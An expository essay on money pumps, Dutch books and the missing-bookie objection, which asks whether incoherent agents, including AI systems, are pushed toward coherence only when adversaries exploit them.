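# Whether incoherent agents are punished only when adversaries exploit them

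## What does it mean to exploit an incoherent agent?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm or a trading program. An agent is coherent when its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and its degrees of belief satisfy the laws of probability, and incoherent otherwise. The classic complaint against incoherence is that somebody who knows an incoherent agent's preferences or beliefs can often put together a series of deals, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent poorer whatever happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it. Writers on AI safety have since predicted that capable artificial agents should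 tend to become coherent, because an agent that loses money this way has a reason to change.

### Preferences and transitivity

A preference is a comparison an agent makes by its own standards. "Coffee is good" rates one item by itself, while "I would rather have coffee than tea" expresses a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction in its discussion of preferences. Decision theory restricts the pattern of an agent's preferences, but not whether the agent prefers coffee or tea.

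The pattern that matters here is expected-utility theory. Call a list of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a prospect. An agent fits the theory if there is some way to give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average:

U(X) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a weekend away has utility 10, a good dinner 4 and nothing 0. An expected-utility maximizer would choose a 50% chance of the weekend over the dinner, because that chance has an expected utility of 5, but would choose the dinner over a 30% chance, which has an expected utility of 3. An agent whose choices all fit some such set of numbers is an expected-utility maximizer, whether or not it calculates expected utilities.

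Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of the theory, works with four axioms that together guarantee that such numbers exist (for prospects with finitely many outcomes):

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
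- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not change the verdict. Someone who prefers the weekend to the dinner also prefers a 10% chance of the weekend to a 10% chance of the dinner.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks the weekend above the dinner and the dinner above nothing, then some gamble between the weekend and nothing beats the dinner, and some other gamble between them loses to it.

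Most of the exploitation stories depend on violations of transitivity, an axiom that is easier to break than it looks. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is then $1,000, which outweighs the prestige. Each of his reasons is sensible, but the three preferences form a cycle. Davidson and colleagues point out that this makes a rational choice among the jobs impossible, since whichever one Mr. S. picks, he prefers another to it.

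Some apparent cycles involve no incoherence. If Mr. S. changed his mind about prestige halfway through, he has two consistent rankings at two different times. An agent that spends money and ends up where it began has not necessarily made a mistake either. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not tricked her, because she wanted the trip. Whether somebody has exploited an agent therefore depends on what the agent wants, and an onlooker who sees only the payments may get that wrong.

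### A money pump

The department head soon realizes he can make money from Mr. S. He charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to move from associate to full professor, then remarks that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor. Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring the story.

The accounting is easier to follow with smaller sums. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online essay, uses slices of pizza and a single one-cent charge, but in this version every swap costs a cent. The agent prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and in each case it would pay more than a cent to swap for the slice it prefers. It starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar.

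| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | mushroom | $1.00 |
| 1 | mushroom + 1 cent | pineapple | $0.99 |
| 2 | pineapple + 1 cent | onion | $0.98 |
| 3 | onion + 1 cent | mushroom | $0.97 |

The agent now has the slice it began with and three cents less. Its preferences have not changed, so it will accept the same three offers again, and after thirty-three rounds it will have lost ninety-nine of its hundred cents. This is a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts every trade and ends up where it started with less money.

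Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the simple pump. The agent in the table judges each offer as if no other would follow, but an agent that knew all three were coming could reason backwards. It would see that once it held onion it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with mushroom and three cents less than it started with. It prefers pineapple to that, so it takes the pineapple, refuses the onion and stops, having paid one cent for a slice it prefers to the original.

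Gustafsson then describes a money pump that works on an agent with foresight by collecting the money at the start. The exploiter announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the sequence. The agent can first pay one cent to keep its mushroom slice. If it declines, it can swap the mushroom for onion, and if it declines that too, it can swap the mushroom for pineapple. The agent would accept the last offer, so at the second it is choosing between onion and pineapple, and it would take the onion. The first offer is therefore a choice between onion and a mushroom slice that costs a cent, and the agent pays the cent. It could keep the mushroom for free by declining all three offers, but its own preferences would lead it to accept a swap. Paying is sensible for an agent with those preferences, so Gustafsson's objection is to the cycle in them.

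He requires in all such arguments that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a buyer who overpays for a car with a hidden fault may still have consistent preferences.

### A Dutch book

Beliefs can also be incoherent. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The laws of probability require every credence to fall in that range and every logical truth to have a credence of 1. They also require that when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds equals the sum of their separate credences. An agent's credences in a claim and its negation must therefore sum to 1.

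To connect credences with money, philosophers treat them as prices. An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim regards £0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, imagines a man named Alan who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. His credences sum to 1.1. A bookie sells him a ticket on each claim at Alan's own prices:

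| | Bet A: pays £1 if all whales are mammals | Bet B: pays £1 if not all whales are mammals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan pays | £0.60 | £0.50 | £1.10 |
| Net result if all are | +£0.40 | −£0.50 | −£0.10 |
| Net result if not all are | −£0.60 | +£0.50 | −£0.10 |

Alan pays £1.10 and gets back exactly £1 whether or not all whales are mammals. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose. Buying Bet A at £0.60 has the same results as selling a ticket on "not all whales are mammals" for £0.40. In Bet B Alan buys that same ticket for £0.50, so he loses the £0.10 difference. If his credences had summed to less than 1, the bookie would have bought both bets from him instead.

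Exploitation differs from an ordinary losing bet. Mahtani's other gambler, Betty, pays £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if a fair coin has landed heads, and the coin has landed tails. She has lost money, but she might have won, and her credences are coherent. With Alan, the bookie can design the bets from a list of his credences, without knowing anything about whales.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against it (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). The size of the best available Dutch book also measures how incoherent the agent is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) defines this size as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake, and shows that it equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. For Alan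 the profit is £0.10 on two £1 tickets, or 0.05 per pound staked. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from his own.

Coherence is still a modest standard. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. She will lose nearly every bet she makes on her forecasts, but no Dutch book exists against her.

### Vulnerability, loss and change

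"Alan is open to a sure loss", "Alan will lose money" and "Alan will correct his credences" are separate claims, though it is easy to slide from each to the next. I will call them "vulnerability", "loss" and "change".

De Finetti's theorem establishes only vulnerability. If Alan's credences break the laws of probability, then there is a set of bets on which he is sure to lose, but the theorem doesn't establish that anyone will offer him those bets or that he will take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "sure loss" means a loss if the parties actually place and settle the bets, and that breaking the axioms does not guarantee an actual loss. The same two bets with the sides reversed would guarantee Alan a gain of £0.10. The case for vulnerability is weaker still for preferences, because money pumps rely on premises about how agents foresee and plan, and Gustafsson himself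 finds only something close to a money pump in support of continuity.

Incoherent agents are often vulnerable to exploitation without losing anything. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen language models for the probabilities of various stock returns and computed the profit that a bettor could lock in against the answers, which was often sizable. But nobody could trade against those forecasts, so the models and their users lost nothing from them. Christensen (1996) records a similar doubt about people, namely that no clever bookie knows their credences and can force them to bet.

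An agent can also suffer losses without changing. Mr. S. may go on paying the department head for years. Grace thinks that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence, but remarks that coherence arguments will not "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures", and she looks for ways they could have an effect. The agent may notice the waste and revise its preferences. Its makers, or a selection process that rewards success, may produce more coherent versions of it. Or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Each of these is an incentive, but Grace adds that an incentive for something does not mean it will happen; hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure have not made humans coherent.

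An incoherent agent can also change without first losing anything. Andrews proposes computing the best Dutch book against a model's answers and using its size as a penalty during training, so that the developer corrects the model before anyone bets against it.

None of this settles who, if anyone, turns vulnerability into loss. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a trade, bet, negotiation or game. Most counterparties are not looking for weaknesses. A grocer who sells Mr. S. a loaf at the marked price does not know or need to know how he ranks professorships. An exploiter, or adversary, is a counterparty that searches for another agent's weakness and profits from it. To do so, the exploiter has to learn the agent's preferences or credences, find the inconsistency, design the trades and get the agent to accept them.

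On one view, an inconsistency costs an agent money only when some counterparty goes looking for it, because nothing else would arrange the right trades in the right order and direction. *Agency and Coherence*, a short and avowedly speculative online essay, proposes a milder version. It imagines a population of simple self-copying creatures with random reflexes. When only mindless matter surrounds them, the incoherent creatures waste effort only when they happen to meet a trap. Once coherent agents appear, they actively seek out the incoherent ones as sources of resources. If that is right, the pressure on an agent to become coherent depends heavily on which other agents are in its environment and how hard they are looking for agents to exploit. On the stronger view, an incoherent agent with no exploiters around it loses nothing by being incoherent and has no practical reason to change.

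## Does a sure loss matter if nobody is there to collect it?

Philosophers debated whether exploiters matter long before anyone applied the question to artificial agents. According to the Dutch-book argument for the laws of probability, if Alan's credences expose him to a sure loss, they are irrational. The missing-bookie objection is that if nobody will ever exploit this vulnerability, it gives Alan no practical reason to change his credences.

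### The objection

Even friends of the Dutch-book argument grant that bookies able to exploit incoherent agents are rare. The philosopher David Lewis, who devised a well-known Dutch-book argument about how beliefs should change with new evidence, remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" (quoted in Schwarz 2018, *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*). Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), lists Putnam, Kyburg, Glymour, and Kennedy and Chihara among the critics who doubted that anyone is likely to meet a cunning enough bettor.

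In a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek (2008) compares the bookie to the risk of dying painfully in Venice. Staying away from Venice avoids that risk, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A traveller should ask how likely it is and what else Venice has to offer. Similarly, Alan should care about the bookie only as far as he thinks that the bookie exists, means him harm and will take whichever side of each bet does the damage. The laws of probability can't require him to believe that such a bookie exists.

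Alan's sure loss was £0.10 on a pair of £1 tickets. If he puts the chance of meeting the bookie at one in a thousand, his expected loss is a hundredth of a penny, which is too little to justify the effort of revising his credences about whales. The loss grows with the stakes. At £10,000 a ticket, the same credences would lose him £1,000 if he met the bookie, and his expected loss would be £1. So the practical case for coherence depends on how many exploiters there are and how much Alan will let them stake.

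An agent can also decline to bet, since a credence of 0.6 is an opinion and doesn't oblige her to trade. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, explains that the usual story assumes the agent announces a price for each claim and undertakes to trade at that price for any stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some presentations simply assume that the agent will accept the bets. But Hájek points out that even in a neighbourhood full of mercenary bookies, a person could turn down every offer she saw coming. Sometimes she should, as Schwarz shows with the claim "I will not buy any bets today". Someone might be nearly certain of that claim and still be foolish to pay much for a bet on it, because buying the bet makes the claim false.

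Refusing is harder when the bets arrive one after another. Hájek recounts that Levi and Maher argued a far-sighted agent would foresee the loss and refuse the bets, and that Skyrms replied that the bookie can arrange them so that the agent loses anyway. Gustafsson's up-front money pump is a similar scheme for exploiting cyclic preferences. An agent that never trades with strangers avoids all of these schemes but also misses good deals.

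Christensen's "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991) makes a different objection, which Hájek summarises. Suppose that a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone whose credences broke the laws of probability. Breaking them would be a bad idea, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the credences as credences. Losing money to a bookie looks like a milder version of the same punishment. Christensen also observes that a husband and wife who disagree about the odds are jointly open to a Dutch book. If he gives rain a credence of 0.7 and she gives it 0.4, a bookie can sell him a £1 ticket on rain for £0.70, buy an identical ticket from her for £0.40 and keep £0.30 whatever the weather, even though neither spouse has made a mistake.

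### The bookie as a dramatic device

Most defenders concede the point about bookies but deny that it matters. They can appeal to Ramsey, who thought it absurd for a person to choose differently when the same options are presented in another form, and who saw that anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability would do this. His essay makes this complaint first and mentions the cunning better and the sure loss in the next sentence.

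The absurdity in Alan's case is that his credences put two prices, £0.50 and £0.40, on the same ticket. The bookie can therefore sell it to him at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. Armendt calls Alan's condition "divided-mind inconsistency", meaning that he gives two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing at the same time. Armendt takes this to be a flaw whether or not anyone trades on it. The bookie makes the flaw easy to see, which is why Skyrms calls him a dramatic device. Skyrms also criticises his own side for using the bettor to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability.

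Armendt allows that the flaw may be minor, that it may occur only in complicated situations, and that a rich enough reward for being inconsistent may outweigh it. But critics have questioned whether it is a flaw at all, because an agent who prices a package differently from its parts may not be pricing the same thing twice. Suppose Alan needs £2 for the bus home and somebody offers him two tickets that might each pay £1. One payout is almost useless to him but two would get him home, so he can sensibly value the pair at more than the sum of its parts.

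Skyrms answers that payoffs should be measured in utility, not money, since the bus fare example shows only that the values of sums of money don't always add up neatly. He compares using it as an objection to adding values to rejecting arithmetic because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol don't make two quarts. I think this reply works, but it creates a problem for defenders of the Dutch book argument. Hájek notes that utilities are usually defined for an agent whose preferences already satisfy axioms like those of expected-utility theory. Such an agent can already be represented as having coherent credences, so the Dutch book argument has little left to prove.

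### Beliefs without bets

Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) accepts that the sure loss is a symptom of a defect but denies that the defect is inconsistent preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti could treat Alan's trouble as a matter of preference because they defined a degree of belief by the bets a person would take. Christensen thinks this ties belief too tightly to preference. The laws of probability are interesting as a standard only because a person can break them, for instance by being more confident that dinner will be sausages than that it will be sausages or pasta. If a person can hold a belief without the other beliefs that ought to go with it, they can also hold it without the usual betting preferences.

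He then imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. Something would still be wrong with an agent who was more confident that there would be sausages than that there would be sausages or pasta, and it would be a stretch to say that the problem lay in the preferences the agent would have if it developed any.

Christensen's replacement argument relies on a looser connection between credences and bets. He says a credence of two-thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one. The person doesn't have to take the bet, since she may dislike risk or need the money, but other things being equal, she should regard those odds as fair. If someone could use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, and could work this out by reasoning alone, then something is wrong with the odds. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs too. Christensen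 offers this as a way of showing that the laws of probability fit intuitions people have before they learn any probability theory, not as a conclusive proof.

Patrick Maher objected in 1997 that arguments of this kind beg the question against people who doubt that credences must sum to 1. A gambler who knows almost nothing about a horse might have credence 0.3 that it will win and 0.3 that it won't. Her credences sum to 0.6, so she is incoherent. To make a Dutch book against her, a bookie would have to buy two £1 tickets from her at £0.30 each, one on the horse winning and one on it not winning, and so collect £1 for his £0.60. But she may have a policy of paying at most £0.30 for either ticket and asking at least £0.70 to sell one, and no bookie can guarantee a profit against that policy. Christensen's premise would rule out her policy by assuming that a credence fixes a single fair price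 for both buying and selling, which people who doubt that credences must sum to 1 have no reason to accept.

I find Maher's objection hard to answer as a point about proof, although Hájek records that Christensen revised the argument in 2004 and that Maher criticised the revision too. The objection also matters for exploitation in practice, because an agent that keeps a wide enough gap between its buying and selling prices can be badly incoherent and still offer a bookie no sure profit.

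### A defect in the disposition

Another reply is that Alan's credences are defective even if no bookie is around, just as a front door with a broken lock is defective even in a village without burglars. On this view, they are defective because a bookie who did turn up could guarantee him a loss.

Schwarz turns this thought into an argument by imagining a double who has exactly Alan's credences, cares only about the money to be made on whatever deal is in front of him, and does meet the bookie. The double takes both bets and loses £0.10 that he could have kept. Schwarz places the fault in the double's beliefs, because his desires are strange but not irrational, and his method of choosing, which is to maximize expected utility, is sound. Whether a belief is rational doesn't depend on what a person wants or on who offers him a bet. Alan has the same beliefs, so they are irrational in him too,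 even if he never meets a bookie.

Schwarz himself has some doubts about one of the steps. The double is supposed to be irrational because his choices add up to a sure loss, but by stipulation he doesn't care about the total. He cares about one deal at a time, and on each deal he did as well as he expected to. If he did care about the total, it would be harder to explain why he took both bets.

The reply also depends on coherent people not having the same weakness. Hájek points out that everyone who violates a given norm will eventually die, but this is no argument for the norm, because everyone who obeys it will die too. The Dutch-book argument meets this condition, because Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the laws of probability.

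Even if these arguments succeed, they don't show that an incoherent agent must become coherent. An agent that is unlikely to be exploited can admit the flaw and reasonably attend to something else, just as a homeowner in a safe village can leave a broken lock alone and spend his money on the roof.

### Ordinary choices as bets

Some defenders say that there is no shortage of bookies because every risky choice is a bet. Ramsey's example was going to the station, which is a bet that the train will run. An agent therefore cannot avoid betting by declining to go, since staying at home is a bet too. Armendt makes the point more cautiously, saying that wagers represent the choices people make under imperfect knowledge "imperfectly, no doubt", but well enough to be useful.

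A sure loss can occur without an adversary. Suppose a traveller has credence 0.6 that the last train will run and 0.5 that it won't. A non-refundable train ticket is worth £10 to her if the train runs and nothing if it doesn't, so she will pay up to £6 for it. A seat on the night coach is worth £10 to her if the train doesn't run and nothing if it does, so she will pay up to £5 for it. If the railway happens to charge £6 and the coach company £5, she buys both and spends £11 on travel worth £10 to her whatever happens. Neither company knows her credences or is trying to exploit her.

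But the traveller faces a sure loss only if the train costs no more than £6, the coach no more than £5, and the two together more than £10. If each fare were equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10, that would happen about once in 200 times, and she would lose about £0.33 on average when it did. An exploiter who knew her credences would charge £6 and £5 every time. She may also lose money in other ways, such as by overpaying for one ticket, but those losses need a separate account. As a defence of the Dutch book, the reply shows only that a sure loss could happen without an exploiter, and that it rarely would.

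### Czech books

An exploiter also has to pick the right side of each bet. Skyrms describes a rich bookie who will buy or sell two contracts at one ounce of gold each. One pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the other pays a pound if Molly wins. He will also buy or sell, for four ounces, a contract that pays a pound if either of them wins. A clever bettor buys the two separate contracts for two ounces, sells the bookie the combined one for four, and has made two ounces before the race begins. Skyrms then supposes that the bookie will face only one bettor, who for whatever reason always buys the combined contract and sells the two separate ones. The bookie now makes two ounces a round because his prices are incoherent. Skyrms calls the case extreme and absurd, but says there are less trivial ones in which a bookie would also do well to post incoherent odds.

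In "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005), Hájek raises an objection to the Dutch book argument. If an agent's prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Reversing every bet gives what Hájek calls a Czech book, which guarantees the agent a gain. Nobody can make either kind of book with a coherent agent at its own fair prices. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to be incoherent.

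Whether Alan gains or loses therefore depends on the counterparty. He loses £0.10 to a cunning bookie and gains £0.10 from a generous or muddled one who takes the other side. If the counterparty tosses a coin for each ticket to decide who buys and who sells, Alan's average result is zero, however incoherent he is, because he is as likely to buy each ticket as to sell it at the same price. Hájek notes in the survey that a "bumbling idiot" could sell someone a losing set of bets by accident, but the same person could just as easily sell a winning set.

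Hájek's own repair is to extend the argument from bets that the agent regards as fair to bets that it regards as fair or favourable, since an agent who regards £0.50 as a fair price for a ticket will also buy it for less. Everyone can then make a sure gain. Mahtani's gambler Betty, who is coherent and has credence 0.5 in heads, would buy a £1 ticket on heads for £0.40 and another on tails for £0.40, which guarantees her a profit of £0.20. But only incoherent agents can face a sure loss. By Betty's credences, every bet she accepts has an expected value of zero or more, so any collection of them does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value.

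The repair restores the asymmetry that the Dutch-book argument needs. Incoherence exposes Alan to sure losses that Betty can't suffer, and it gives him no sure gains that she can't also get. But this asymmetry concerns which sets of bets exist, so whether Alan ends the year richer or poorer still depends on which bets people offer him.

### What is rational and what happens

The replies to the missing-bookie objection support the normative claim that incoherent credences are irrational, mostly by removing the bookie from the argument. But the bookie was also supposed to push agents towards coherence, so without one, the prediction that incoherent agents will tend to become coherent needs another cause.

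Christensen's agents without preferences are the extreme case. They never trade or want anything, so nothing they do could cost them money or let a rival outcompete them. If his argument works, their beliefs are still defective and could stay that way forever. Joyce goes further in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* and sets the Dutch book aside, because he thinks its pragmatic character makes it unsuitable for justifying a standard for beliefs. He starts instead from a measure of how accurate a set of credences is. That may well be the better foundation for probability, but it is even less useful for predicting what will happen to an incoherent agent.

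Ramsey thought of the laws of probability as an extension of logic to partial beliefs. Hardly anyone doubts that believing a contradiction is a mistake, but people go on believing contradictions, because being wrong doesn't by itself lead them to correct the mistake. The same is true of incoherence. An agent might correct its incoherence without a bookie, after noticing that it had given the same bet two different prices. But this happens only in agents that check their own prices and care about the result, and the philosophical arguments don't establish how many of those there are.

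Predicting whether agents will become coherent would require a theory that Skyrms chose not to pursue, about what odds a bookie should post given what he knows about the bettors he is likely to meet. Skyrms judged that a general theory of this kind would be extremely complicated and would lose the simple link between odds and belief. He wanted a foundation for probability, so he looked for a deeper inconsistency instead. A bookie who expects clever bettors has good reason to make his odds coherent, but one who expects only the bettor who always trades the wrong way round would give up two ounces of gold a round by doing so.

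## How much does an adversary add to the costs that an indifferent world already imposes?

Writers on AI safety want the prediction that Skyrms didn't make, because they want to know what capable machines will be like. Much of their argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which presents his case, warns that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. It counts a system as exploited whenever the system gives up resources and gets nothing it values in return. This definition doesn't require an opponent, so it covers someone who drives in circles all night as well as someone who pays a swindler.

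Here, "waste" means a loss that nobody arranged, and "exploitation" means a loss that an exploiter arranged and kept the proceeds from. Incoherence can cause either. If it causes a lot of waste, agents have a reason to become coherent even without adversaries, who only add to that reason. If it causes hardly any, the pressure to become coherent depends on adversaries.

### Waste without an opponent

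The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that incoherent agents can waste resources even when no adversary exploits them. In an example he borrows from Omohundro, a person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and therefore spends a lot of time in taxis. The drivers earn their fares without needing to know about the cycle. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that the penny in his pizza story can stand for the time spent moving slices around, a loss that doesn't benefit anyone.

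His most developed example has no trading partner at all. Robert, a hospital administrator, cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines. He has then valued a life at $1,000,000 or more in one ward and at less than about $33,000 in another. The same money could have saved thirty people instead of one, and nobody is richer for the twenty-nine deaths. Yudkowsky's general claim is that if no single price per life fits Robert's choices, then he could have moved the money around and saved more people. (The claim needs a qualification for large, indivisible options that don't fit the remaining budget.)

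Robert's inconsistency loses lives immediately because all his options are on one list and compete for one budget. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the loss depends more on luck. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples. She lost them because she met a price of four apples per orange when she was buying oranges and prices of two and three when she was selling them. If every stall had charged three apples per orange all day, the same willingness to trade would not have lost her anything. In a market with one going price, someone would have to quote Alice special prices to profit from her.

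An agent can also waste resources by refusing trades. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs his argument with another alignment researcher. His example is an agent that won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. If it had accepted both trades, it would have the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. No exploiter can profit from these refusals, because a money pump works only on an agent that accepts trades.

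In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that real systems that control valuable resources usually can't be money-pumped, "for the obvious competitive reason", but that nothing equally strong stops them from passing up sure gains. His example is a market made up of Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Each offer has a loser who blocks it, so the market refuses both, although together they would have brought a net gain of two peppers. Soares replies that sufficiently capable participants would accept both offers and split the peppers, but he agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. Neither offers measurements, but if they are right, losses that somebody can collect get corrected first, which is some support for the view that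 adversaries matter.

### Who would pump a superintelligence?

*Agency and Coherence* describes coherent creatures that hunt incoherent ones for their resources, but it also allows for some pressure toward coherence before any adversary appears. A creature that never undoes its own work reaches useful situations more often than one that does, so it leaves more copies. According to the essay, most machine learning models train in a "solipsistic" world, where they receive data in isolation and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to predict or act better. They face less pressure to become coherent than they would among scheming rivals, though the essay acknowledges that even this weaker pressure adds up with enough training.

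A reader commenting under the essay points out that staying coherent uses resources. Suppose one agent never errs and takes one unit of time per step, while another takes 0.99 units but errs on 1% of its steps. If a single error loses the race, the faster agent still wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps, because 0.99^68 is just over a half. In longer races the careful agent wins more often. The reader adds that this calculation stops applying once a coherent agent can exploit the other, because errors then no longer occur at random.

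Human traders might try to exploit a superintelligence's incoherent preferences in financial markets or negotiations, but it could learn to be careful there without making the rest of its preferences coherent. Similarly, Mr. S. could learn to distrust his department head and still have circular preferences among jobs.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an online essay about Omohundro's argument, notes that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't generally lose money again and again through the same blatant trick. An AI that could keep its losses similarly small would have little reason to become fully rational. An expected-utility maximizer would find those avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to share that attitude. The essay argues that the case for becoming more rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where someone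 is likely to exploit any weakness. It also allows that members of a group might all give up some rationality to get along.

Removing an inconsistency also has a drawback, because the agent has to give up one of its preferences. Mr. S. could break his cycle, and stop the department head from pumping him, by deciding that he would rather be a full professor at $5,000 than an assistant professor at $6,000. But the next time somebody offered him those two jobs, he would take the one that his present self likes less. If the department head exists and would keep offering trades, the change is probably worth it. If there is no department head, Mr. S. would give up $1,000 of salary without saving any $25 fees. An agent deciding whether to reform itself has to compare the preference it would lose with the losses it expects if it stays inconsistent, and an adversary changes only those expected losses.

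### Adversaries inside the reasoner

Some theoretical work builds adversaries into the definition of good reasoning. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. The ordinary laws of probability are too strict for this because they require complete confidence in every logical truth, even those nobody has had time to work out.

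Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its listed prices. Suppose it lists "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once a proof appears, the reasoner has to pay out $1 on each share, so it loses 50 cents a day for as long as it keeps that price. The trader only ever had a limited sum at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the reasoner when the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible winnings are not. By their criterion, a good reasoner is one that no trader can exploit using a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

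This is weaker than a ban on Dutch books. The reasoner may lose money to a trader, as long as the losses don't grow forever. Its probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit of infinite time, so on any particular day it can be as incoherent as Alan.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, the standard for good reasoning depends on how clever the traders are. They note that a tighter limit on the traders' computing time would produce "dumber" reasoners that run faster. This gives some support to the view that good reasoning depends on who else is around, and that a reasoner needs to find the right answers promptly only if someone would exploit it for being slow.

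But the traders don't have to exist outside the reasoner. The algorithm that satisfies the criterion combines all the possible fast traders into one "supertrader", taking more of them into account each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Such prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at another, there is some price in between at which it does neither. The reasoner can run the whole procedure alone, much as Andrews proposes using the best Dutch book against a model as a penalty during training.

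So an agent can get the benefit of adversaries by simulating them, but it may not have a reason to. The simulation takes a great deal of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as theoretically interesting but impractical. A hermit who expects no visitors and loses little through waste might sensibly skip the simulation.

### Three routes from loss to change

Adversaries matter to a different degree on each of Grace's three routes to coherence: self-reform, correction by makers or selection, and competition.

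For self-reform, she imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access, and part of that pays for morning classes. Somebody might want this arrangement, but if the assistant just likes gym memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving money away for nothing by its own standards. Since it likes money, it has a reason to change. The salesperson needn't have known anything about its preferences, because offering an upgrade and then a discount is ordinary selling.

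AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page that Grace wrote soon afterwards, sets out what self-reform would require:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread across many preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss moves the agent towards coherence. It might conclude instead that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade along the way.
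- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

An adversary affects the second condition, and may help meet the first by making the losses easier to notice. It does nothing to meet the other two, so an agent could encounter exploiters every day and never become coherent.

An agent's makers and owners can notice a problem from what it spends, even without an adversary. Grace's example is an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and has an assistant that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The assistant may be consistent about Tuesdays, but the pair could have done better, so the owner has a reason to fix the assistant. Training can work in the same way. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's description of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. A training process that rewards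 having more apples will tend to remove this habit, even if the traders in the training environment never adapt to the agent.

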